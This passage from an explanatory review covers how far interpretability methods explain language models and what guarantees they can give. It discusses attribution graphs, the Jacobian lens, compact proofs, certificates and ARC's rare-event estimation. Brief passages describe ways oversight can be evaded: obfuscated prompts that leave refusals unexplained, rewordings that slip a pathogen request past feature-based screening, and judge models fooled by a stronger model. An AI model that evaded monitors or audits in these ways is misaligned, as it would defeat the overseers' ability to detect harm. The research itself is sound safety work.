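These errors cover only the outputs of the MLPs and are averaged over layers. If they are squared errors, like the ones that training minimised, Haiku's error of 21.7% means that the missing part of its MLP outputs is typically almost half as long as the outputs themselves, since √0.217 is about 0.47.

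### Running the replacement

Reconstruction error doesn't show whether the missing part affects the model's answers. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model that uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP output and leaves the attention layers unchanged. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time.

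The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This left out the easiest tokens, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. But the replacement uses all of the original's attention layers, so even a 100% match rate would not mean that the features explain the whole model. Errors also build up, because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoder was trained only on inputs from the original model.

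The researchers therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study. They run the original model, find the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs at every layer and token, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also keep the attention patterns (how much each head draws from each earlier token) and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would guarantee the match even if every feature were useless.

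Fixing these quantities makes the effect of one feature on another linear, so we can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times a weight, and the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for capitals and 1 from an error term. We can account for five sixths of its input, but the rest comes from the error term, which has no arrows into it and which no one can interpret.

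Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph is free of error terms. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The stricter replacement score counts only influence that they can trace back to the prompt. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence can be traced back two steps. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Both scores take the attention patterns as given.

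A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the nodes and arrows that matter least and count them as unexplained. The example below shows the effect on one graph, for a prompt where the model has to finish the acronym of an invented security group.

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
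| 27 | 0.58 |

Even 55 nodes are hard to take in, so people group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram with perhaps a dozen boxes. The researchers chose not to score these diagrams because they deliberately omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate only that a prompt is about mathematics. The published scores therefore apply to the graphs, not to the simpler diagrams that most readers will remember.

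### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and features for the word "capital" together activate features that promote "Austin".

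The researchers tested this on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital led it to give answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model represents the state in an intermediate step, and that this step affects the answer.

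But the two-step path is only part of the mechanism. Some arrows run directly from Dallas features to Austin features, so the model also uses a shortcut that doesn't involve Texas. One late feature makes "Austin" less likely just when the model is about to produce it. The researchers suspect that such features regulate confidence. In many experiments, they had to push a feature well below zero to change the output, even though setting it to zero should have removed its effect. They think this is because the features capture their mechanisms incompletely.

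Addition allows a more exact check because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot when each feature is active across all of them. For 36 + 59, Haiku uses one path to find the last digit and another to find the approximate size of the answer, then combines them to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

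The plots also showed that the researchers had mislabelled several addition features when they relied on example texts. For instance, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many features involved in refusing a request, where nobody can list all the cases.

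Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and they say the rate is difficult to quantify precisely. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. So the estimate is a success rate for the method and doesn't mean that they understand a quarter of Haiku.

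### What the graphs omit

The most serious omission is attention. The researchers fix the attention patterns, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that certain heads attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Researchers had already found such heads, called induction heads, in much smaller models, so in this case the newer method explains less than the older ones.

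The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. Haiku correctly answered "B" when asked to choose the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on text following the label "(B)", but did not show how the model picked out 1945. With extra work, the researchers found three features that are active on correct options and affect the answer, but their account of how the model uses them is partly guesswork.

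The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can be important. Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, we need to know why these features were not active. The researchers found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up person, Michael Batkin. This method works only if someone already suspects which comparison to make, because tens of millions of features in the dictionary are inactive on any prompt.

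Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for models with public weights, so people outside the company can now check the method on other models. It too describes the graphs as only partially revealing the steps a model takes to reach an output.

### The multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had earlier examined the step missing from the graph for the wartime question. It studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. The test questions came from MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options labelled A to D. Chinchilla had to work out which option was right and then output its letter, which it did 68% of the time. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, about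 what guessing would give, although it did somewhat better when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers. The smaller model seems to have been able to identify some right answers but not match them to their letters.

Lieberum and colleagues studied only how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions, not how it knows the answer. They used only six subjects in which Chinchilla does especially well. For 128 prompts, they calculated how much each component directly raised the score of the right letter compared with the other three. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Only 45 of them, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, supplied 80% of the positive direct effect.

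This is an impressive reduction, but the 80% leaves out every component that made the right letter less likely, as well as components that affect the answer only through other components. One head in layer 24 had a small direct effect and a large total effect, because it passes information about the right answer to later heads. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this.

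After finding the 45 components, the researchers took on the harder task of explaining the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right label and copy it to the output. A head compares a list of numbers for the current position, called the query, with a list for each earlier token, called the key, to determine how much to draw from that token. On ordinary MMLU questions, three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to preserve a head's performance. By varying the prompts, the researchers found evidence that these dimensions represent a label's place in the list of answers, such as first or third.

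That explanation is incomplete, although this was not apparent from the original questions. It should hold whichever letters serve as labels, but when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, it explained the heads' behaviour only partially. The heads must therefore use something else as well, perhaps including the letters themselves.

Attribution graphs have made this kind of investigation faster. Lindsey and colleagues say that when their method works, an experienced person can usually see the overall picture for a prompt within one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Someone also has to train the dictionary first. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. That is a modest cost for a large company.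 The human time is harder to reduce. At one or two hours each, a thousand prompts would keep one person busy for six months to a year.

### Would a larger dictionary help?

The part of a model's activity that a dictionary fails to reconstruct is sometimes called dark matter. Some of it is probably features that the dictionary is too small to include. Consistent with this, Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error and better completeness and replacement scores. But each increase in size helped less than the one before, and their results don't show whether the error would disappear or level off above zero.

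Dark matter is also unevenly spread. The researchers asked Haiku to write a program that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. A dictionary is trained on typical text and is likely to do badly on unusual text. Attackers have good reason to write unusual prompts, so a model's responses to attacks are likely to be harder to explain.

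A larger dictionary can reconstruct more of the model while making it harder to see what different cases have in common. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" covered only some prompts, and the features became more specialised as the dictionary grew.

A larger dictionary may not match the model's mechanisms any better. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same small change to the 18-layer model and to its corrected replacement, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The match became much worse over further layers. The largest dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones on the direction of the effects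 and considerably worse on their size. Progress in reproducing a model's activations therefore doesn't guarantee progress in reproducing how the model computes them.

Some researchers hope to avoid leaving an unexplained remainder, or "dark matter", by taking apart a network's weights instead of its activations. In this approach, called parameter decomposition, they look for simpler pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. If the pieces do add up, running all of them together reproduces the network exactly, including its attention. Some of the network may still be unexplained, because some inputs may need a great many pieces and some pieces may mean nothing to people. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed parameter decomposition among several approaches that had shown initial success in small-scale settings, which is too little evidence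 to say that it explains any particular share of a large model.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues took a different approach to more recent Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for the part of a model's activations that it could readily express in words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts with a small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token t, and measures how much this changes the final layer at the same token or a later one, t′. They average the result over token positions and a thousand prompts:

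Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Multiplying an activation by Jℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. In one test, the researchers told Sonnet to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the copied sentence, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

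The lens gives each token its own direction. The J-space is the researchers' name for the activations they can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. By their measurements, it accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the activations in any layer. Even for vectors that represent particular concepts, a median of only 6–7% of the variance lies inside it.

That small part has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked Sonnet to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the representation of its choice with that of another item. Swapping only the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping only the part outside, with both changes scaled to the same size. When its J-space is suppressed, the model struggles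 with more complex reasoning but can still write fluently, so the rest of the activations are important for other things.

These results suggest that the share of variance a method captures is a poor measure of how much it explains. A method that reconstructs 90% of the activations could still miss the part that determines what the model says about its own reasoning, which a method that captures only 6% might find. The lens shows which concepts are present at each layer but not how the model gets from one to the next, so it doesn't explain 10% of the computation. It also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

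### From one token to a long answer

Coverage figures for language models usually concern one token at a time, but people rely on answers that contain hundreds or thousands. Suppose that an explanation predicts the model's next token correctly 99.9% of the time, far better than any replacement model has done. If mistakes are independent, the chance of predicting a whole answer of 1,000 tokens is

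0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If an explanation predicts each token with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of predicting 1,000 tokens without a mistake. A model adds each token it writes to its own input, so after the first mistake, the explanation's later predictions are based on the wrong text. If the explanation predicts "safe" where the model writes "unsafe", everything that follows may be different.

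This calculation is too pessimistic for some purposes. Many differences are harmless, such as writing "big" instead of "large". Someone explaining an answer the model has already written can also start from the real text at every token, so mistakes don't accumulate and 99.9% of the tokens are explained. But the remaining 0.1% may include the token at which the answer became incorrect, and the average gives that token no extra weight, though it may be the only one anybody wanted explained.

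### From chosen prompts to the whole model

Researchers can judge how much of a model they understand from their success on a set of prompts only if those prompts are representative of what the model does. Case studies are not meant to be representative. Lindsey and colleagues say their examples show that certain mechanisms exist, but are a biased sample shaped by what their tools can detect.

Random samples avoid this bias but can miss rare behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues scored their graphs on 260 short passages from a public collection of text. If one passage in 10,000 triggers some unusual mechanism, the chance that none of the 260 does is 0.9999²⁶⁰, or about 97%. Even perfect scores would therefore provide almost no evidence about that mechanism. We can also learn little from a sample of ordinary text about long conversations or about prompts from people trying to make the model misbehave.

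We also can't explain a whole model by collecting enough graphs, because each graph takes its attention patterns and error terms from a single prompt and doesn't show what would happen if the prompt changed. Ameisen and colleagues say that research on circuits ultimately aims for a description whose parts and connections mean the same thing on every input, and that their graphs don't achieve this.

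The transcoder's weights from one feature to another are the same for every prompt, and for addition the researchers could use them to see how features work together across all 10,000 sums. Elsewhere the weights are hard to interpret, because millions of features share the same residual stream and nearly all of them end up connected. In about 150 million tokens of text, many of even the strongest positive connections in a sample of features from the 18-layer model joined features that were never active at the same time. These connections may be meaningless side effects of squeezing so many features into one space, or they may be parts of mechanisms that the model uses only on text the researchers didn't check.

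## What can be guaranteed from a partial explanation?

A partial explanation of a neural network could guarantee that the network's answer is right if the unexplained remainder is too small to change that answer. Similarly, an engineer can guarantee that a bridge will carry ten tonnes without knowing everything about its steel, as long as she can limit how much the unknown part could weaken it. So far, this approach has worked for neural networks only when the network is small or the question is narrow. Barez and colleagues see a clear gap between mechanistic explanation and reliable safety guarantees.

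### Four kinds of guarantee

Researchers use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Guarantee | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bound over all inputs | The network is right on at least 95% of all possible inputs | The true figure may be much higher, and nobody knows which inputs fail |
| Certificate for a region | The output moves by at most 0.5 if each input value changes by at most 0.1 | An input may lie outside the region |
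| Statistical bound on a distribution | With 95% confidence, the network fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs of this type | The sample may have been unlucky, or future inputs may be of another type |
| Estimate with a measured average error | The failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, and such estimates are usually within 30% | This network may be an exception |

A proof is a stronger kind of guarantee than an estimate, but it is not always more useful. A proof that a network is right on at least 1% of inputs is less useful than a good estimate that it is right on 99%.

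Random testing can put a statistical bound on a network's failure rate without any explanation of the network. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 random tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 tests without a failure support the third claim in the table. Showing in the same way that failures are rarer than one in a billion would take about three billion tests. Explanations could help most where testing can't provide a guarantee, which is for claims about every input or about very rare failures.

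### Turning an explanation into a proof

A compact proof establishes a bound on a network's performance and takes less computation to check than running the network on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 small transformers they had trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 parameters. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all possible lists.

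Each network's attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. For the list 12, 40, 7, 41, the number 41 gets about 77% of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

To turn this account into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program, called a verifier, that computes a number from the network's weights. They prove that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. They use the explanation to choose what to calculate, but the proof doesn't assume that the explanation is true. If the explanation is wrong, the bound will be low but still valid.

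A verifier that ignores the network's structure has to run the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

A better verifier uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network gives the right answer for 20, 20, 50, 10 and for 30, 30, 50, 10, as well as for a few similar lists, it must also give the right answer for 20, 30, 50, 10, because a mixture of two wrong numbers can't distort the output more than the worse of the two would alone. The verifier therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers. It also assumes the worst possible order for each list, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because order has little effect on the output.

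An even shorter proof relies on the finding that attention rises steadily with the size of a number. When the largest number is much larger than the others, the verifier treats the sufficiently small numbers as one group and assumes the network copies whichever of them would cause the largest error.

| What the verifier checks | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
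| Every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The same, with small numbers grouped together | 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 verifiers and found the same trade-off throughout, with shorter proofs giving looser bounds. The bound also depended on how well the explanation fitted the network. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern.

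Sampling is a better way to estimate the accuracy of one of these networks. Accuracy on a random sample of 10,000 lists would typically be within about 0.03 percentage points of the true accuracy, whereas the 95.3% bound is more than four points too low. The proof's advantage is that an unlucky sample can't make its bound wrong.

### A toy bound

A small example shows why understanding a network can tighten a bound. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where x, y and z are parts of the input. The network is right whenever this sum is positive. Suppose also that y is either 1 or 2, and that x and z each have two possible values.

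| y | f(x, y) | g(y, z) | Smallest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 or 10 | −7 or −6 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 |

The lead is always at least 2, so the network is always right. We could prove this by checking every combination of x, y and z, which would take 262,144 checks if each had 64 possible values. Finding the minimum of f and the minimum of g separately would take only 2 × 64² = 8,192 checks. But in the example these minimums are 1 and −7, so they only prove that the lead is at least −6, which doesn't show that the network is always right. The bound is too low because f is smallest when y is 2 and g is smallest when y is 1, and y can't be both.

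But g depends mostly on y and only slightly on z, so we can replace g with its average for each y, which is −6.5 or 2.5, and add that to f. The smallest total is then 9 − 6.5 = 2.5. The rest of g is never below −0.5, so the lead is at least 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. This proves that the network is always right without checking every combination. Gross and colleagues used this trick in the third verifier, where it raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

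### Small errors that add up

When nobody knows how the unexplained parts of a network combine, a proof has to cover the worst case. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and 100 unexplained errors each raise or lower that lead by 0.01. If the signs of the errors are independent and random, they typically change the lead by a total of about 0.1, and the network is almost never wrong. But in the worst case they all lower the lead, by a total of 1, so the proof fails.

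Depth can make this much worse. If each of ten layers could double any error it receives, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 10. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one layer, when they replaced several of the matrices that determine attention with simple approximations. Each approximation had a small error, but the worst-case error of the combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up in practice.

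Yip and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they explained an MLP's neurons as thin rectangles under a curve. They could prove only that the error was at most 48% to 70% of the quantity being approximated, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The bound was loose partly because errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too crowded in one place and too sparse next to it, and Yip and colleagues didn't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

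Researchers can also use a weak bound to find where an explanation fails. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine shuffles, and their verifier gave a bound of 0% for about half of them. Many of these networks departed from the explanation. In some, for instance, a quantity that should be constant under the explanation varied from neuron to neuron. The average bound was 91.7% among the 55 networks without such departures, compared with 50.4% across all 100.

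*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations, since a tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. This is reasonable, but a good explanation can still get a low grade if nobody has found a good way to bound its errors.

### Certificates for inputs near a given one

Proofs about every input are much harder for networks that process images or text, so researchers often prove claims only for a region around chosen inputs. Even this guarantees more than testing those inputs alone, as the toy network that computes h₁ − 2h₂ shows. Suppose the proposed circuit is h₁ alone, with h₂, which is normally max(0, a + b − 1), held at zero. When a is 1 and b is 0, the circuit and the network both output 1, so a test on that input would show no difference. But if a and b can each increase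 by 0.1, h₂ can reach 0.2 and the two outputs can differ by 0.4. A certificate that they differ by at most 0.5 would hold for changes of up to 0.1, but not for changes of up to 0.2.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan calculate such certificates automatically. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then use existing verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs over the whole region. For a second type of certificate, they replace the parts outside the circuit with other values. The software covers every value those parts could take on inputs within the region, rather than a single value such as the average.

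They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". In their example, a network has six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each on or off. Component 1 copies x₂, components 2 and 3 copy x₁, components 4 and 5 are on when exactly one input is on, and component 6 is always off. The output is on when an odd number of components are on, which happens exactly when x₂ is on.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Example | What it rules out |
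|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | At least one component is essential |
| Locally minimal | 1, 2, 3 | No single component can go |
| Subset-minimal | 2, 4 | No group of components can go |
| Smallest possible | 1 | No smaller circuit exists |

The second circuit isn't subset-minimal, because components 2 and 3 cancel and can be removed together. Stronger forms of minimality usually take more checks, each of which is a verification problem. For a network with 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes roughly 10 checks, while ensuring that a circuit is locally minimal can take up to about a million.

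Hadad and colleagues tested their method on vision networks that are standard in verification research and far smaller than large language models. Their circuits were much more robust than those found by sampling, which could stop matching the network after extremely small changes to the input. But the certificate covers only inputs within the region, and it doesn't explain what a circuit's parts do.

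### Certifying the features of a language model

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied similar methods to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a language model's activations as features. They first showed how easily the features can change. In one example, the most active features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen were about pathogens. After a slight rewording that kept the meaning, the most active features were about workplace culture. Someone screening requests by these features would have blocked the original sentence and allowed the reworded one.

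They measured this in five families of models with up to about two billion parameters by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a change. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of the 20 features shared in the worst layer, a Jaccard index of 0.27. Rephrasing the whole sentence left about 2. For GPT-2's transcoder, the index was 0.70 after a single synonym replacement.

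Replacing one word also changed GPT-2's most likely next token 21% of the time, so the features may not be the only cause. The model may have processed the two sentences differently, and a faithful explanation would then have to change too.

For this reason, Ladner and Althoff also calculated how far a feature-based reconstruction could differ from the real activations anywhere in a region around a sentence's activations. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, they proved that the typical error in the first layer was below 1 in every coordinate. That isn't very reassuring, because the changes of wording moved the model's own activations by similar amounts. In later layers, the errors they actually found were also larger, so an overly cautious proof wasn't the only problem.

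Retraining the autoencoder for the sixth layer with verification in mind reduced its proven error by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used 81% fewer features, with an average of about 14 active at once. Yet only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features could be proven to stay in the top 20 throughout the region.

These certificates cover one layer at a time. Verification software can't yet follow a whole region of inputs through a complete language model, so Ladner and Althoff defined a new region at each layer around the activations produced by altered sentences. Other altered sentences could produce activations outside these regions. The certificates also don't show how an error in one layer would affect the next.

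### Certificates for changes to the data

A circuit can also depend too much on the examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* describes a method that addresses this for any automatic search. It deletes examples at random, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this many times. The method includes a component if it appears in more than a chosen share, τ, of the resulting circuits, excludes it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise abstains.

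Suppose that each example has a 90% chance of deletion and τ is 95%. If someone changes five examples, the chance that a run deletes all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Such a run is unaffected by the changes. The other 41% of runs could all turn against the component, but it would still appear in at least 95 − 41 = 54% of them. Six changes would affect up to 47% of runs and could bring the component below half, so the certificate covers at most five changes. In general, the number of changes is the largest whole number r for which

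pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ,

where p is the chance of deleting an example. High values of p therefore allow more changes, but the search then sees only a small fraction of the data at a time.

*Certified Circuits* presents this as a guarantee that the method's decision will not change, which is slightly too strong. Five changes can't take a component out of the majority, but they can lower its share below 95%, and the method would then abstain. The guarantee also holds only at a chosen confidence level, because the method estimates the shares from a limited number of runs.

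The researchers tested the method on three types of vision and language model, including ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, and GPT-2 small. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components than ordinary ones and were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar images. These improvements were measured in tests, and the certificate doesn't guarantee them. A search that returned the same ten attention heads for every dataset would pass the stability test, even if those heads had nothing to do with the task. So this certificate would be more useful when combined with one for faithfulness, like those of Hadad and colleagues.

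### Matching sampling

ARC asks only for mechanistic estimates that match sampling, not for certainty. *Competing with sampling* states this goal more precisely as the matching sampling principle.

According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimating program, and every network with that architecture has an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of its parameter count. Given the explanation and a tolerance ε, the program estimates the network's average output in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output. For example, if a network answers yes half the time and ε is 0.01, the program can take as long as 10,000 runs and must be within 0.005 of the correct average.

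This would be trivial as it stands, since the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts and requires the program to estimate the average over the second part for randomly chosen values of the first. If the first part has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, far too many for an explanation to list.

ARC is most interested in rare disasters. Suppose that a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If we know that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions have a common cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and an explanation that missed the common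 cause would underestimate the risk by a factor of a trillion.

In a compact proof, a false explanation can only weaken the bound. ARC's estimates don't have this guarantee, because ARC doesn't require its estimating program to check the explanation it receives. ARC hopes that a second program could build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as training does, and that the estimates would then be accurate on average over the random choices made in training. Such estimates would be valuable, but the estimate for any one network could still be wrong.

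### Estimates for wide random networks

In May 2026, ARC published a proof that mechanistic estimates can be more efficient than sampling for one type of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* considers networks with random weights and many neurons in every layer. The task is to estimate a given network's average output over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, using its weights and without running it.

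The method, called cumulant propagation, tracks a summary of all the possible activations through the network, layer by layer. The summary consists of cumulants, statistics that describe the shape of a distribution. The first two orders are the averages and covariances (how much the neurons vary, separately and together). Higher orders describe how the distribution differs from a bell curve.

We can roughly estimate a small network's average output by hand. Suppose two neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a standard bell curve. Each neuron has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The next layer computes max(0, 2h₁ − h₂). The quantity 2h₁ − h₂ has an average of 2 × 0.399 − 0.399 = 0.399 and a variance of 4 × 0.341 + 0.341 = 1.70. If we assume this quantity follows a bell curve, we get an average output of 0.74. The true average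 is about 0.65.

The estimate is too high because 2h₁ − h₂ doesn't follow a bell curve. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so a bell curve is a much better approximation. Tracking higher cumulants corrects much of the remaining error. If n is the number of neurons in each layer and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

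For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². ARC's best method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The theorem applies when ε is small enough and the nonlinear step is a polynomial. The factor of n ignores constants, so the method may not be exactly 256 times faster when n is 256.

ARC therefore tested the method on networks with 256 neurons per layer that replace negative numbers with zero. It used about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With four hidden layers, or about 328,000 weights, the best versions generally had a squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling for the same number of operations. With two hidden layers, their error was about 1,000 times smaller. With eight, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order began to do worse than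 sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it for hardware.

### Estimating rare events

The results for rare events may matter more for safety. ARC changed the last step of the network so that each output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. ARC compared its method with sampling that used 5,695 runs and a similar number of operations.

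If an event happens once in 569,500 inputs, about 99% of such samples will miss it and give an estimate of zero. The other 1% will give an estimate at least 100 times too high. At probabilities this low, ARC's method had a typical error of less than 30%. For events almost 100 times rarer, it was still more accurate than sampling and the other methods tested.

These results are impressive, but they depend on the networks being random. Training can make particular combinations of neurons important, and then high-order cumulants that we could ignore in a random network have a large effect on the output. ARC thinks an explanation could specify which cumulants to track and a program could update the explanation after every training step, but it has no such method yet. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports only partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes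 only the weights after that layer.

Depth is a problem even for random networks. ARC conjectures that the error of a mechanistic estimate depends on the number of layers divided by the number of neurons in each, so a deeper network would have to be wider to get the same accuracy. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, or when the network is narrow and the estimates must be extremely precise.

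### Specifications, inputs and remainders

Every guarantee of these kinds requires a formal specification of what the network should do. This is easy for a network that finds the largest of four numbers, because a simple program can check the answer. Nobody has a similar definition of a harmful reply. ARC suggests using other AI models to judge whether an output is catastrophic, but acknowledges that a more capable model might fool them. A guarantee would then limit how often the judging models flag an output, which could differ from how often the model does harm.

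A guarantee also depends on which inputs it covers and how likely they are. Gross and colleagues counted every list of four numbers equally. Their networks copy numbers below about 7 less reliably than larger ones, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 lists, about 0.014% of the total, consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6. A network could get all of them wrong and still be right on more than 99.98% of lists, so a guarantee of 99.98% would be worthless to someone who only asks about small numbers. People also can't write down a formula for the distribution of future conversations with a language model, as they can for a bell curve, and ARC lists input distributions known only through examples as an open problem.

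Finally, we need to know how much the unexplained remainder could change the result. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, which is close to ARC's approach. This could be reasonable when inputs arise by chance, but it is riskier when someone chooses them on purpose. In the earlier example with 100 small errors, a random input almost never makes them all push in the same direction, but an attacker would look for an input that does.

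## What is a partial explanation good for without a guarantee?

When researchers find a mechanism in a neural network and confirm it by intervening on it, they have good evidence that it exists, even if they understand little else about the model. Partial explanations are less useful for showing that a mechanism is absent, because a search that finds nothing is conclusive only if it covered everywhere the mechanism could be. Nobody has searched a large language model that thoroughly, and the best feature dictionaries still leave part of the activations unexplained.

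### How much a clean audit should reassure us

Suppose one model in ten has a harmful hidden mechanism, and an audit finds it in 80% of those models and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the mechanism and the audit misses 20 of them. The 900 harmless models also pass. So 20 of the 920 models that pass have the mechanism, which is about 2.2%, compared with 10% of all the models.

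| Chance that the audit finds a mechanism that is there | Chance that a model has it after a clean audit |
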